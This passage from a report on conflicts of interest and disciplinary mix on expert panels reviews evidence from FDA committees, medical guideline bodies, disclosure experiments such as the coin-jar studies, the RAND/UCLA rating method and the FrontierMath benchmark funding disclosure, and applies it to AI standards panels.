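Newer research on committee members has mostly found small differences or none. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, analysed 476 votes at 34 meetings of the FDA's committee on digestive-system drugs between 1998 and 2018. The odds ratio for members with ties to the sponsor was 1.18, with an interval of 0.56 to 2.39. That range includes both no effect and Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49, so the study doesn't contradict hers. Members with ties to the sponsor cast only 33 of the votes, all before 2006.

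A Japanese gout guideline came closer to an experiment. Eight of its 26 panel members had received between ¥500,000 and ¥5 million from companies. The rules let them join the discussion but not vote. Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members*, asked them to cast trial votes that wouldn't count. The votes were on whether to give drugs that lower uric acid to people with high uric acid who also had kidney disease, high blood pressure or heart failure.

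The eight members with conflicts were no more favourable to the drugs than the 18 without. On kidney disease, seven of the eight supported conditional use, as did 17 of the 18. On heart failure, four of the eight chose the firmest recommendation against the drugs, compared with two of the 18.

This design avoids the problem of comparing different drugs, but eight people is a very small group. They knew that somebody would analyse their votes, so they may have been stricter than usual to avoid suspicion. They also took part in the discussion, and if they swayed their colleagues, the two groups would have voted alike for that reason. Hisatome has received research grants and lecture fees from several drug companies.

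*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of FDA committees and described the evidence on members' votes as mixed. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

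Those ratios make the difference look larger than it is in practice because most speakers support approval anyway. If 85% of speakers without conflicts backed a drug, an odds ratio of 3 would raise the figure to 94%, a relative increase of only 11%. A study of 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023, reported in HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* (2025), found a difference of that size. Selection probably explains much of it. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting, and companies have little reason to fly in patients their drugs have harmed.

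Some committee members also have ties that the older voting studies would have missed. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the members who represent patients and consumers. At 38% of 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one of these members was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% of meetings the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Kanter, who earlier published as Pham-Kanter, didn't test whether these members voted differently. But a researcher relying on the conflicts announced at the meeting would often have counted them as having no ties.

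### What research exists on AI experts

No published study appears to have compared the votes or recommendations of AI panel members with and without industry ties. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, in which experts give their opinions but don't have to agree on a rule or accept its consequences.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 experts whether companies trying to build human-level AI should adopt 50 safety practices, such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. Fifty-one replied, anonymously. Staff of AI companies, who had the most obvious financial interest, were the most supportive. They averaged 1.54 on a scale from –2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.36 for respondents from civil society and 1.16 for academics.

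This doesn't show that company employees would write stricter standards. The survey's organisers chose people who knew about safety and governance, and these employees may not think like the rest of their company. The list also included practices that some of the companies already followed or planned to adopt, so employees who agreed with it were partly endorsing their own employer. It is also easy to support outside audits in general. A standards committee has to decide how often they happen, what the auditor can see and whether a bad result stops a release, and those decisions create the burden on an employer.

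The difference is also less certain than it appears from the published statistics. Schuett and colleagues compared 2,285 individual ratings, but these came from 51 people, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups when they examined the practices one at a time.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a larger survey of researchers, found little difference between those in industry and those in universities. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% in both groups. Industry respondents were slightly more optimistic about the overall effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. Their median probability of an "extremely good" outcome was 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both groups.

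Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to the work of a panel. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They gave AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. The main results combine everyone's answers, so they don't show whether developers' own employees agreed. In their statement on competing interests, the researchers argue that anonymity and combined reporting limit the influence of individual interests. These measures limit the influence of one unusual participant, but averaging preserves the effect of an interest that many experts share. If the study's public data include each expert's type of employer, others could compare the answers of developers' employees with everyone else's.

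Comparing experts by workplace has another weakness, because academics can have industry ties too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla in which a large majority of the computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. A group of such academics is a poor substitute for experts without ties, and using it as one could understate industry influence.

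Affiliations alone can miss most of these ties, as with the International AI Safety Report's list of contributors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which concerns research on how computers process language, cites an analysis of 22 million scientific articles across many fields, in which fewer than 5% of authors with more than one affiliation listed both a university and a company.

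Disclosure statements may not fill the gap. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the papers it examined had industry ties, but only one in five indicated any. When the ties of reviewers and editors were also counted, only about one in five papers seemed independent of industry. Papers with and without ties also differed in the topics they covered. The researchers couldn't tell whether industry money had helped scientists become prominent or companies had sought out scientists who already were. The medical studies have the same difficulty establishing cause.

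Industry can also shape the evidence before a panel meets. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies both fund much of the research on their products and control the data independent researchers need. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025) links company funding to how often a paper is cited and which papers it cites. This influence could affect even panel members without industry ties, because all members read the same literature. But neither paper measures whether industry-funded experts judge AI systems to be safer than other experts do.

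Researchers can compare FDA committee members' votes with their conflicts of interest because the transcripts record the votes and at least some of the conflicts. The EU's Scientific Panel on AI already publishes its members' declarations of interest. If it also published how each member voted on alerts about particular models, researchers could begin to make the same comparison.

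## Does disclosing interests reduce bias?

Nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure, and some require nothing else, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure takes little money or effort, and it lets experts keep their outside ties and stay on the panel. But it leaves the interest in place, so it can reduce bias only if it changes how someone behaves.

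Suppose an AI developer offers a consulting contract to an engineer who sits on a standards committee. If she would have to declare the contract, she may turn it down (deterrence). If she accepts and declares it, she may take more care to be fair (restraint). Her colleagues and the standard's readers may give her arguments less weight (discounting), or the committee's organisers may keep her from working on the clauses that affect her client (action by the convening body). The evidence for these effects varies a good deal, and all but deterrence depend on her declaring the contract.

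### Missing and incomplete declarations

Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, examined 290 medical guidelines from 95 national and international organisations, all posted on a US government website in 2012. Only 51% stated whether committee members had financial ties to drug and device companies. At least 63% of the organisations received money from such companies, but only four guidelines disclosed the organisation's own ties.

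Bastian (2016) notes in *Nondisclosure of Financial Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* that studies in 2004 and 2010 had found disclosure rates for committee members about the same as these.

A missing disclosure statement doesn't show that the authors had anything to declare. Checking that requires an independent record, such as the one in Denmark, where doctors must get official permission before they take a drug company's money and the health authority publishes their names. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2013), Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues used this register to check 254 doctors who had written 45 guidelines. They found that 53% had a tie to a drug company from the previous three years. At least one of these doctors was an author on 43 of the guidelines, but only one guideline disclosed any ties.

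Some of the Danish ties may have been harmless, because Bindslev and colleagues counted links to any drug company, whether or not the guideline covered its products. The guideline authors may not have been hiding their ties, because probably nobody had asked most of them to declare any. Six of the 14 medical societies involved had a manual for writing guidelines, and none of those manuals included a conflict-of-interest policy.

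In the United States, drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. Davis, Diianni and colleagues used it to check contributors to the 2022 revision of the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (2024). Of the 168 contributors, 92 were US-based physicians whom the database could cover. Fifty-five of those physicians (60%) had received payments between 2016 and 2019, totaling $14.2 million.

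"Undisclosed" in that title means that the public couldn't see the ties. Contributors may still have declared them to the manual's publisher, the American Psychiatric Association. According to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding*, the association had collected declarations but not published them, so the researchers had nothing to compare with the database. The association also said that it had barred decision-makers from receiving more than $5,000 from industry and that an independent committee had reviewed everyone else's interests.

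The $14.2 million was also unevenly spread. The 12 people who worked on the chapter about movement disorders caused by medication accounted for $8.4 million of it. About 71% of the total was for research. An oncologist who studies industry payments told The Transmitter that many of the others had probably received no more than a free meal.

To test whether experts declare their ties accurately, researchers need both the declarations and an independent record of those ties. Medical journals publish authors' declarations, so Gesel, Baraldi and colleagues (2025) could compare them with the Open Payments database in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest among physician-authors in leading US psychiatry journals*. Brian Piper, who worked on both that study and the one of the psychiatric manual, says in *Ethics Concerns over Undisclosed Conflicts in Psychiatric Guidelines* that looking up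 a doctor in the database takes less than two minutes. The EU publishes the declarations of its Scientific Panel on AI, but readers can't check them in the same way because there seems to be no official register of AI companies' payments to experts.

### Does disclosure deter people from acquiring ties?

Disclosure can reduce bias in the laboratory. Most early experiments gave advisers a conflict of interest they couldn't avoid. *Nothing to declare* (Medical Xpress, 2014) describes research by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid having one.

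Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) summarises research on laws that require companies to disclose payments to doctors. After the US federal law took effect, average payments changed little, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. These laws may have ended some small gifts, such as free meals, but a panel has more reason to worry about a member who earns thousands of dollars from a company's advisory board.

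A Massachusetts law had a clearer effect, with doctors prescribing fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But they also prescribed fewer generic drugs, which companies have much less reason to promote. Doctors may have become more cautious about prescribing in general, so the result doesn't show that the law weakened companies' influence over doctors' choice of drug.

The American Psychiatric Association introduced a financial disclosure policy for the fifth edition of its psychiatric manual, the DSM, published in 2013. Cosgrove and Krimsky (2012), in *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry*, found that the policy had not reduced members' ties. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, reports that nearly 70% of the task force had ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the previous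 edition. Some of that rise may come from better records, because the new policy produced disclosure forms that researchers could count, but there is no sign that members gave up their ties.

Disclosure rules have probably led few experts to give up their ties to companies. An expert has usually consulted for years before a panel invites her to join, and she can't undo that work. Serving on the panel may take a few days a year and pay nothing, while a company may provide much of her income or her laboratory's budget.

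People can also keep an interest while avoiding the requirement to disclose it. Cain argues in the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that a disclosure rule gives people a reason to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when doing so has drawbacks. For example, if a standards committee asked members only for their employer's name, a developer could hire a consultancy to send someone in place of its own engineer.

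### Does disclosure restrain the expert?

The best-known experiment on this question found that disclosure increased bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure by having students estimate the value of coins in jars. The 147 participants acted as either advisers or guessers. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Guessers read an adviser's written suggestion of the jar's value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They earned more for closer guesses.

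In one experiment, people guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, with the help of advisers. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate. Some advisers did too, and their guessers knew this. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guess was too high. Half of these conflicts were disclosed to guessers in large bold type under the advice, and the other half were kept secret.

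| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, secretly | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's average earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

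Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the guesser knew about their conflict. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Or advisers may expect the guesser to discount their advice, and inflate it to compensate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

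One flaw in the coin-jar task was that people tended to underestimate the value of the coins, so inflated advice happened to push their guesses towards the truth. A guesser who sensibly discounted suspicious advice could end up further from the right answer. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, at $18.14, but individual guesses were more scattered than without it, so the typical error was still larger.

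Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. In it, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each guesser kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write out their disclosures by hand. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 on average when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had disclosed it. Guessers discounted the disclosed advice by about $14,400 more, but this was less than the roughly $19,300 that advisers had added. Guessers earned 87 cents per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

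Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three examples. In one experiment, advisers could build a reputation, and the people they advised learned how good earlier advice had been. In another, the people being advised could punish bad advice. In the third, Sah found that disclosure reduced bias among advisers who, like doctors, worked under a strong norm of putting clients first, and disclosure may have reminded them of that duty.

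Cain and Banker argue that these results don't carry over to medicine, because the experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. In the study of reputations, for example, advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it, so the guesser later saw proof that they had lied. Real advisers can usually defend what they said, and many believe it. *Policy solutions to conflicts of interest* describes how advisers who feel entitled to a benefit, or trust in their own professionalism, can accept a conflict and sincerely think they are unbiased, which makes the bias hard for them to restrain.

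Cain is partly defending his own experiments. Some rulebooks for medical panels would treat that as a non-financial interest, though the article's disclosure statement lists no conflicts. But the criticism applies well to expert panels. Nobody ever finds out whether a panel was right about how many false alarms are worth one averted death, or how much risk from an AI system is acceptable, so a member can lean towards a company for years without anyone being able to prove it.

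In other ways, exaggerating is harder on a panel than it was in these experiments. The guessers were students who knew less than their advisers and had nobody else to ask. Panel members speak to colleagues who have read the same studies, will meet them again and may decide whether to invite them onto the next committee. Competition may help too. Deck and Tracy ran their own coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and they conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But most panel members don't compete for their colleagues' business, and a company may reward a consultant for opinions her colleagues dislike.

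None of these experiments tested a panel whose members had to discuss the evidence and agree on a recommendation. They show that disclosure can make advice worse, but the doubling of exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment is a poor guide to how much a cardiologist would change her argument after declaring a speaking fee.

### Do colleagues and readers discount the advice?

To discount advice for a conflict of interest, people need some idea of how far the interest has pushed it. They also find it hard to ignore a number, even one they know is unreliable. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, and others that it was random. These warnings had no significant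 effect, and the students' answers still followed the suggestions.

Disclosure can also create social pressure to accept advice. Cain and Banker describe experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more obliged to comply, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decide away from the adviser. Sah writes in *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) that a disclosure may even increase trust if people take the disclosed interest as a sign of expertise. Sah recommends involving outside third parties and giving recipients time to deliberate.

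Both effects could easily occur on a panel. When a respected engineer discloses that she advises the company under discussion, her colleagues may be reluctant to seem to question her integrity. They may also conclude that she knows the technology better than they do. Written comments or a secret ballot might reduce the pressure, since members would not have to disagree with her face to face, as they would when seeking consensus in a meeting.

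Panel members have the advantage of experience over the students. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced people who know how much to discount advice, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies. Someone who has spent ten years on drug reviews may recognise the arguments that a company's consultants tend to make.

However, a large trial found that experienced reviewers did not discount research when authors' conflicts of interest were disclosed. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which normally hides authors' declarations from reviewers. Software randomly showed the declarations to some of each manuscript's reviewers and withheld them from others, so the researchers could compare ratings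 of the same paper.

Reviewers who saw the declarations gave papers an average of 2.74 on a five-point scale of overall quality, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. The 95% interval for that difference ran from –0.05 to 0.26, so any marking down was tiny. The journal's editors had previously said that only a difference of about 0.4 would change their decision on a paper.

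In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the declarations remembered seeing them, so most hadn't missed the information. Reviewers also said that conflicts of interest mattered and that they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group, their answers hardly differed from the scores they had actually given.

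The journal's broad definition of a conflict may explain part of this result. Its form counted many kinds of funding, and of the 525 papers with a conflict, only 115 reported money from a company, while 140 reported government money. Reviewers had little reason to mark down a paper because of a government grant. The average marks for company-funded papers were also almost the same, at 2.88 and 2.85, but there were too few of these papers to rule out a modest effect. The trial also can't show that reviewers should have given lower marks, since an author with a conflict may have written a sound paper.

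John and colleagues point out that nobody had told the reviewers what to do with a declaration. The reviewers could have recommended rejection, looked harder at the methods or asked for another opinion, and there is no agreed answer. Panel members often face the same problem. The trial resembles a panel's work in that real experts appraised real research, but the reviewers didn't know the authors' names and never had to argue with them.

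People who read a finished guideline or standard have even less information to work with. Suppose three of the 15 people who wrote an AI safety standard consult for developers. All 15 agreed on a single text, and the declarations don't show who wrote which clause or who gave way to whom, so a hospital choosing an AI system can't correct a testing requirement for the three consultants' influence. The hospital can look for another standard or ask an independent expert to check this one, but it may have little choice if the law refers to this standard.

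### Does disclosure help the convening body to act?

The most favourable evidence comes from organisations that act on the declarations they receive. Campsall and colleagues asked guideline producers which of 18 procedures for handling conflicts of interest they used. The procedures ranged from collecting declarations to barring companies from choosing committee members. Sixty organisations, which had produced 158 of the guidelines, gave details.

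Each additional procedure was associated with 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32% more against them. The number of favourable recommendations across all drugs and devices, patented or not, didn't change. You would expect this pattern if the procedures limited commercial influence, because companies earn most from products that nobody else can sell.

Disclosure to the organisation can't explain the pattern by itself, because 59 of the 60 organisations already required members to declare their financial interests. They differed more in the measures that these declarations made possible. For example, 65% required a chair without conflicts, and 60% kept members with conflicts out of the discussion, drafting and voting on related recommendations.

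The study doesn't prove that the procedures caused the difference. Organisations that are careful about conflicts may also be more careful about evidence, and so recommend fewer expensive new drugs. Recommendations against patented products were also rare, at about one for every five guidelines, so the 32% increase is a small number of recommendations.

Many organisations also failed to follow their own rules. Forty-one of the 60 required most committee members to be free of conflicts, but 25 of those 41 published at least one guideline in which most members disclosed ties to industry. Only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with violations. Even NICE, which has unusually detailed rules, has had difficulty applying them. Bastian cites researchers who conducted interviews there and found that guideline developers were often unaware of possible conflicts. The researchers recommended training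 for committee chairs.

Published declarations at least let outsiders see when an organisation breaks its rules. Readers could count the conflicted members of those 25 organisations' committees because the guidelines listed their ties. The American Psychiatric Association may have enforced its $5,000 limit strictly, but it published neither the declarations for its psychiatric manual nor a record of the discussions. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the 2024 study, told The Transmitter that without transcripts or published reasons, nobody can assess whether the ties affected the text.

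### Who knew that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath?

A well-documented disclosure failure in AI involved a benchmark, a set of test questions for comparing AI models. Panels use benchmark results as evidence of what models can do, so an undisclosed interest in a benchmark can affect a panel's work even when every member has declared all their interests.

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, though many people assumed that no AI company had them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI's involvement became public only when the company announced a record score on the test.

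The main first-hand sources are *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong in which Epoch AI staff took part, and Epoch AI's later statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Together they show that the information came out in stages.

| When | What Epoch AI disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| While the mathematicians were writing problems | That an AI company was paying, without naming it | Some of the mathematicians |
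| November 2024 | Nothing about OpenAI in the paper that introduced the benchmark | The public |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark", in the paper's fifth version | The public |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's ownership of the 300 problems and its access to them and their solutions | The public, including the mathematicians |

The December version of the paper appeared a few hours before OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's record score of about 25%. That version's acknowledgement disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that the company had the answers.

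Epoch AI's two explanations for the delay don't quite match. In the LessWrong discussion, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the contract specifically prevented the organisation from disclosing the funding source or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later stated that it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. In both explanations, Epoch AI accepted that the mathematicians should have known more. Participants in the discussion thought some of the mathematicians would have refused to take part had they known.

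There is no evidence that OpenAI's money or access inflated the score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI employee, said the company had not used them to guide the development of o3 at all. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said the organisation couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

The terms of access mattered more than the funding. A company that has a benchmark's problems can test many versions of a model on them and keep whichever does best, without training on the answers, which its competitors can't do. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had given "support" might have suspected some favouritism by Epoch AI and missed this advantage. A panel that asks its members who pays them, but not what the payer gets in return, can make the same mistake.

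Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information about each benchmark. It also contacted the FrontierMath mathematicians individually. Its *Support Us* page now lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates, including a March 2025 grant for improvements to FrontierMath. The page covers only donations, so readers still depend on separate disclosures to learn about work that companies commission.

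Epoch AI also changed the test. In its January statement, it said it was completing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI could then run OpenAI's models on these problems and check whether their scores held up, which is much better than leaving readers to guess how far to discount OpenAI's own result. However, OpenAI would still get the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

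## Does the mix of disciplines change what a panel decides?

Disclosing members' interests doesn't change who sits on a panel. An organiser who worries that heart surgeons favour heart surgery can instead give some of the seats to doctors who don't operate. Some medical panels record each member's judgement as a number, so researchers can measure what difference the mix of members makes.

### Rating a procedure from 1 to 9

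In the 1980s, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients didn't need, or failed to offer ones they did need. Clinical trials couldn't settle this because they rarely cover the full variety of patients whom doctors see. The researchers therefore developed a method that combines the published evidence with the judgement of a panel of 7 to 15 experts. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains it step by step.

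The organisers review the literature and write a list of scenarios, each describing one kind of patient. One might describe a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries and a low to moderate surgical risk. Some lists have had about 200 scenarios and others more than 3,000. Panel members first work alone, rating the procedure for each scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), ignoring cost. Then they meet for a day or two, see how the group's ratings were spread, discuss the scenarios they disagreed on and rate everything again individually.

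The median, or middle, of the final ratings decides the result. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate" for that scenario, 4 to 6 makes it "uncertain" and 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate". If members disagree strongly, the result is "uncertain" whatever the median. Definitions of disagreement vary, but a common rule for nine members requires at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9.

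| Panel | Ratings | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| A generalist who gives 5 replaces a specialist who gave 8 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | Uncertain |
| A divided panel | 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | Uncertain, because of disagreement |

Replacing one member can change the result if the other ratings are close to a boundary. The replacement changes the result here because it moves a rating from above the middle to below it. Replacing the member who gave 9 with one who gave 7 would have made no difference.

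On the divided panel, six of the nine members think the procedure is appropriate, but the three who think it is harmful are enough to stop the panel from finding it appropriate. An organiser who gives one discipline three seats therefore gives it something close to a veto, if its members agree.

The scenarios a panel considers also affect what it decides. Murphy, Black and colleagues, in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, advise organisers to choose the details in each scenario carefully. If the scenarios never mention a patient's age, for example, the panel cannot give different advice for older patients, whatever its mix of disciplines.

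### Do people who perform a procedure rate it higher?

The mix of disciplines usually changes what a panel decides. In *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) reanalysed a nine-member RAND panel's ratings of how appropriate surgery was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's largest artery. Three members were vascular surgeons, who perform the operation. Across 782 scenarios, the surgeons' ratings averaged 5.1 and the other six doctors' ratings averaged 4.5.

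For 221 of the scenarios, the panel also rated whether the operation was necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it. The surgeons' ratings averaged 6.8 and the other panelists' averaged 5.8. These were final ratings, so the difference remained after the panel's discussion.

The three surgeons' ratings averaged 0.6 higher on the main scale than those of the other six members, and the overall average was 4.7. With six surgeons and three other doctors, it would have been 4.9 if the extra surgeons had rated like the first three. Most results would probably have stayed the same, but scenarios near a boundary could have changed. Despite its 782 scenarios, the study is small, because it compares only three surgeons with six other people.

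In *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels*, Coulter (1995) compared two nine-member RAND panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain, one made up entirely of chiropractors and the other of chiropractors and medical doctors. The all-chiropractor panel was more likely to rate a use of manipulation as appropriate. But even that panel rated more uses inappropriate than appropriate, as did the mixed panel.

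Because there was only one panel of each kind, some of the difference may come from the individual members. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested how much similar panels differ by convening three mixed panels for each of two procedures. According to Fitch and colleagues, the three panels on hysterectomy agreed with one another less than the three on operations to restore the heart's blood supply, for which the evidence was much stronger. The choice of individuals seems to matter more when the evidence is weak, as it is for many questions about AI.

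*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) provides the broadest evidence, covering 22 studies that compared members within a group and 30 that compared groups. Practitioners who performed a procedure tended to consider it more appropriate than those who didn't. Specialty was the only characteristic with much general evidence behind it, and there was no clear pattern by country. The EU and UN scientific panels on AI limit how many members can share a nationality but reserve no seats for any discipline. Nationality may matter more for AI than for medical procedures, because governments compete over AI.

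Hutchings and Raine also found that people whose work was subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. The same could happen when an AI company's engineers help write the tests their own models must pass. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, company staff were the most supportive of safety practices, but they didn't have to agree on a pass mark.

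Several things could explain why practitioners favour their own procedures. Surgeons may earn more by operating more, may have chosen their specialty because they believed in it, or may know better than others which patients will benefit. Employers seem to matter too. An American survey asked doctors about coronary angiography, an X-ray test of the heart's arteries. Doctors at hospitals that offered bypass surgery and angioplasty rated the test as more appropriate for uncomplicated cases than doctors at other hospitals did. Doctors who worked for health maintenance organisations, which have an incentive to limit spending, rated it as less appropriate.

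Money can't fully explain why specialists favour screening. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a critique of Canada's breast-screening guidelines, argues that many Canadian specialists already have long waiting lists and are unlikely to earn more from extra screening. If these specialists still favour it, a rule about income won't change their opinion, and the panel's organiser has to decide how many seats to give them.

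### Radiologists and breast screening

The Canadian dispute is partly about how much a panel's advice on mammograms changes when radiologists help write it. Norris, Burda and colleagues (2012), in *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines*, looked for such an effect in 12 guidelines on screening women in their forties. The guidelines had 178 physician authors in total.

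| | Recommended routine screening | Did not recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist among the authors | 5 | 0 |
| No radiologist | 3 | 4 |

All five guidelines with a radiologist on the panel recommended routine screening, compared with three of the seven without one. Cochrane's review gives a relative risk of 2.10, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 4.77, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one. The raw percentages give a ratio of 2.3, and the published figure is probably lower because of a standard correction for the zero in the table. If one of the five guidelines had recommended against routine screening, the raw ratio would have fallen to 1.9.

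The other results from Norris and colleagues fit the same pattern. Primary care doctors made up 38% of the people who wrote guidelines recommending routine screening and 90% of those who wrote guidelines that didn't recommend it. Guidelines were also more likely to recommend screening when their lead author had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease.

None of this shows that adding a radiologist to a panel changes its guideline. A radiologists' society would probably appoint radiologists and recommend screening, whichever members wrote the text. An organisation of family doctors would appoint family doctors, who may see more of the anxiety that false alarms cause. The organisation's outlook could explain both its choice of authors and its recommendation, and 12 guidelines are far too few to separate the effect of that outlook from the effect of the authors' disciplines.

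A similar difference appears in the research that panels read. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* examined 59 conclusions from 50 reviews. Screening was favoured in 12 of the 19 conclusions by clinicians (63%), compared with 13 of the 40 by other authors (32%). A panel without radiologists may therefore still rely on a review by clinicians who favour screening.

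These comparisons can't show which group was right. Much of the disagreement over screening is about how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one death, and a radiologist who has seen cancers found too late may sincerely give a different answer from a family doctor. A mixed panel is useful for questions like this because its members have to argue openly about the trade-off.

### When every discipline makes the same mistake

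Suppose a panel has three surgeons who rate an operation 7, three statisticians who rate it 5 and three family doctors who rate it 3. The surgeons' high ratings and the family doctors' low ratings offset each other, so the median is 5 and the panel calls the operation uncertain.

Now suppose the published trials left out a serious side effect, which made everyone's rating two points too high. The ratings are 9, 7 and 5, the median is 7, and no rating is low enough to count as disagreement, so a panel with the same three disciplines calls the operation appropriate. Adding a fourth discipline that relies on the same trials wouldn't help. Adding a member who knows how to find unpublished results might, because she would bring new information as well as a different leaning.

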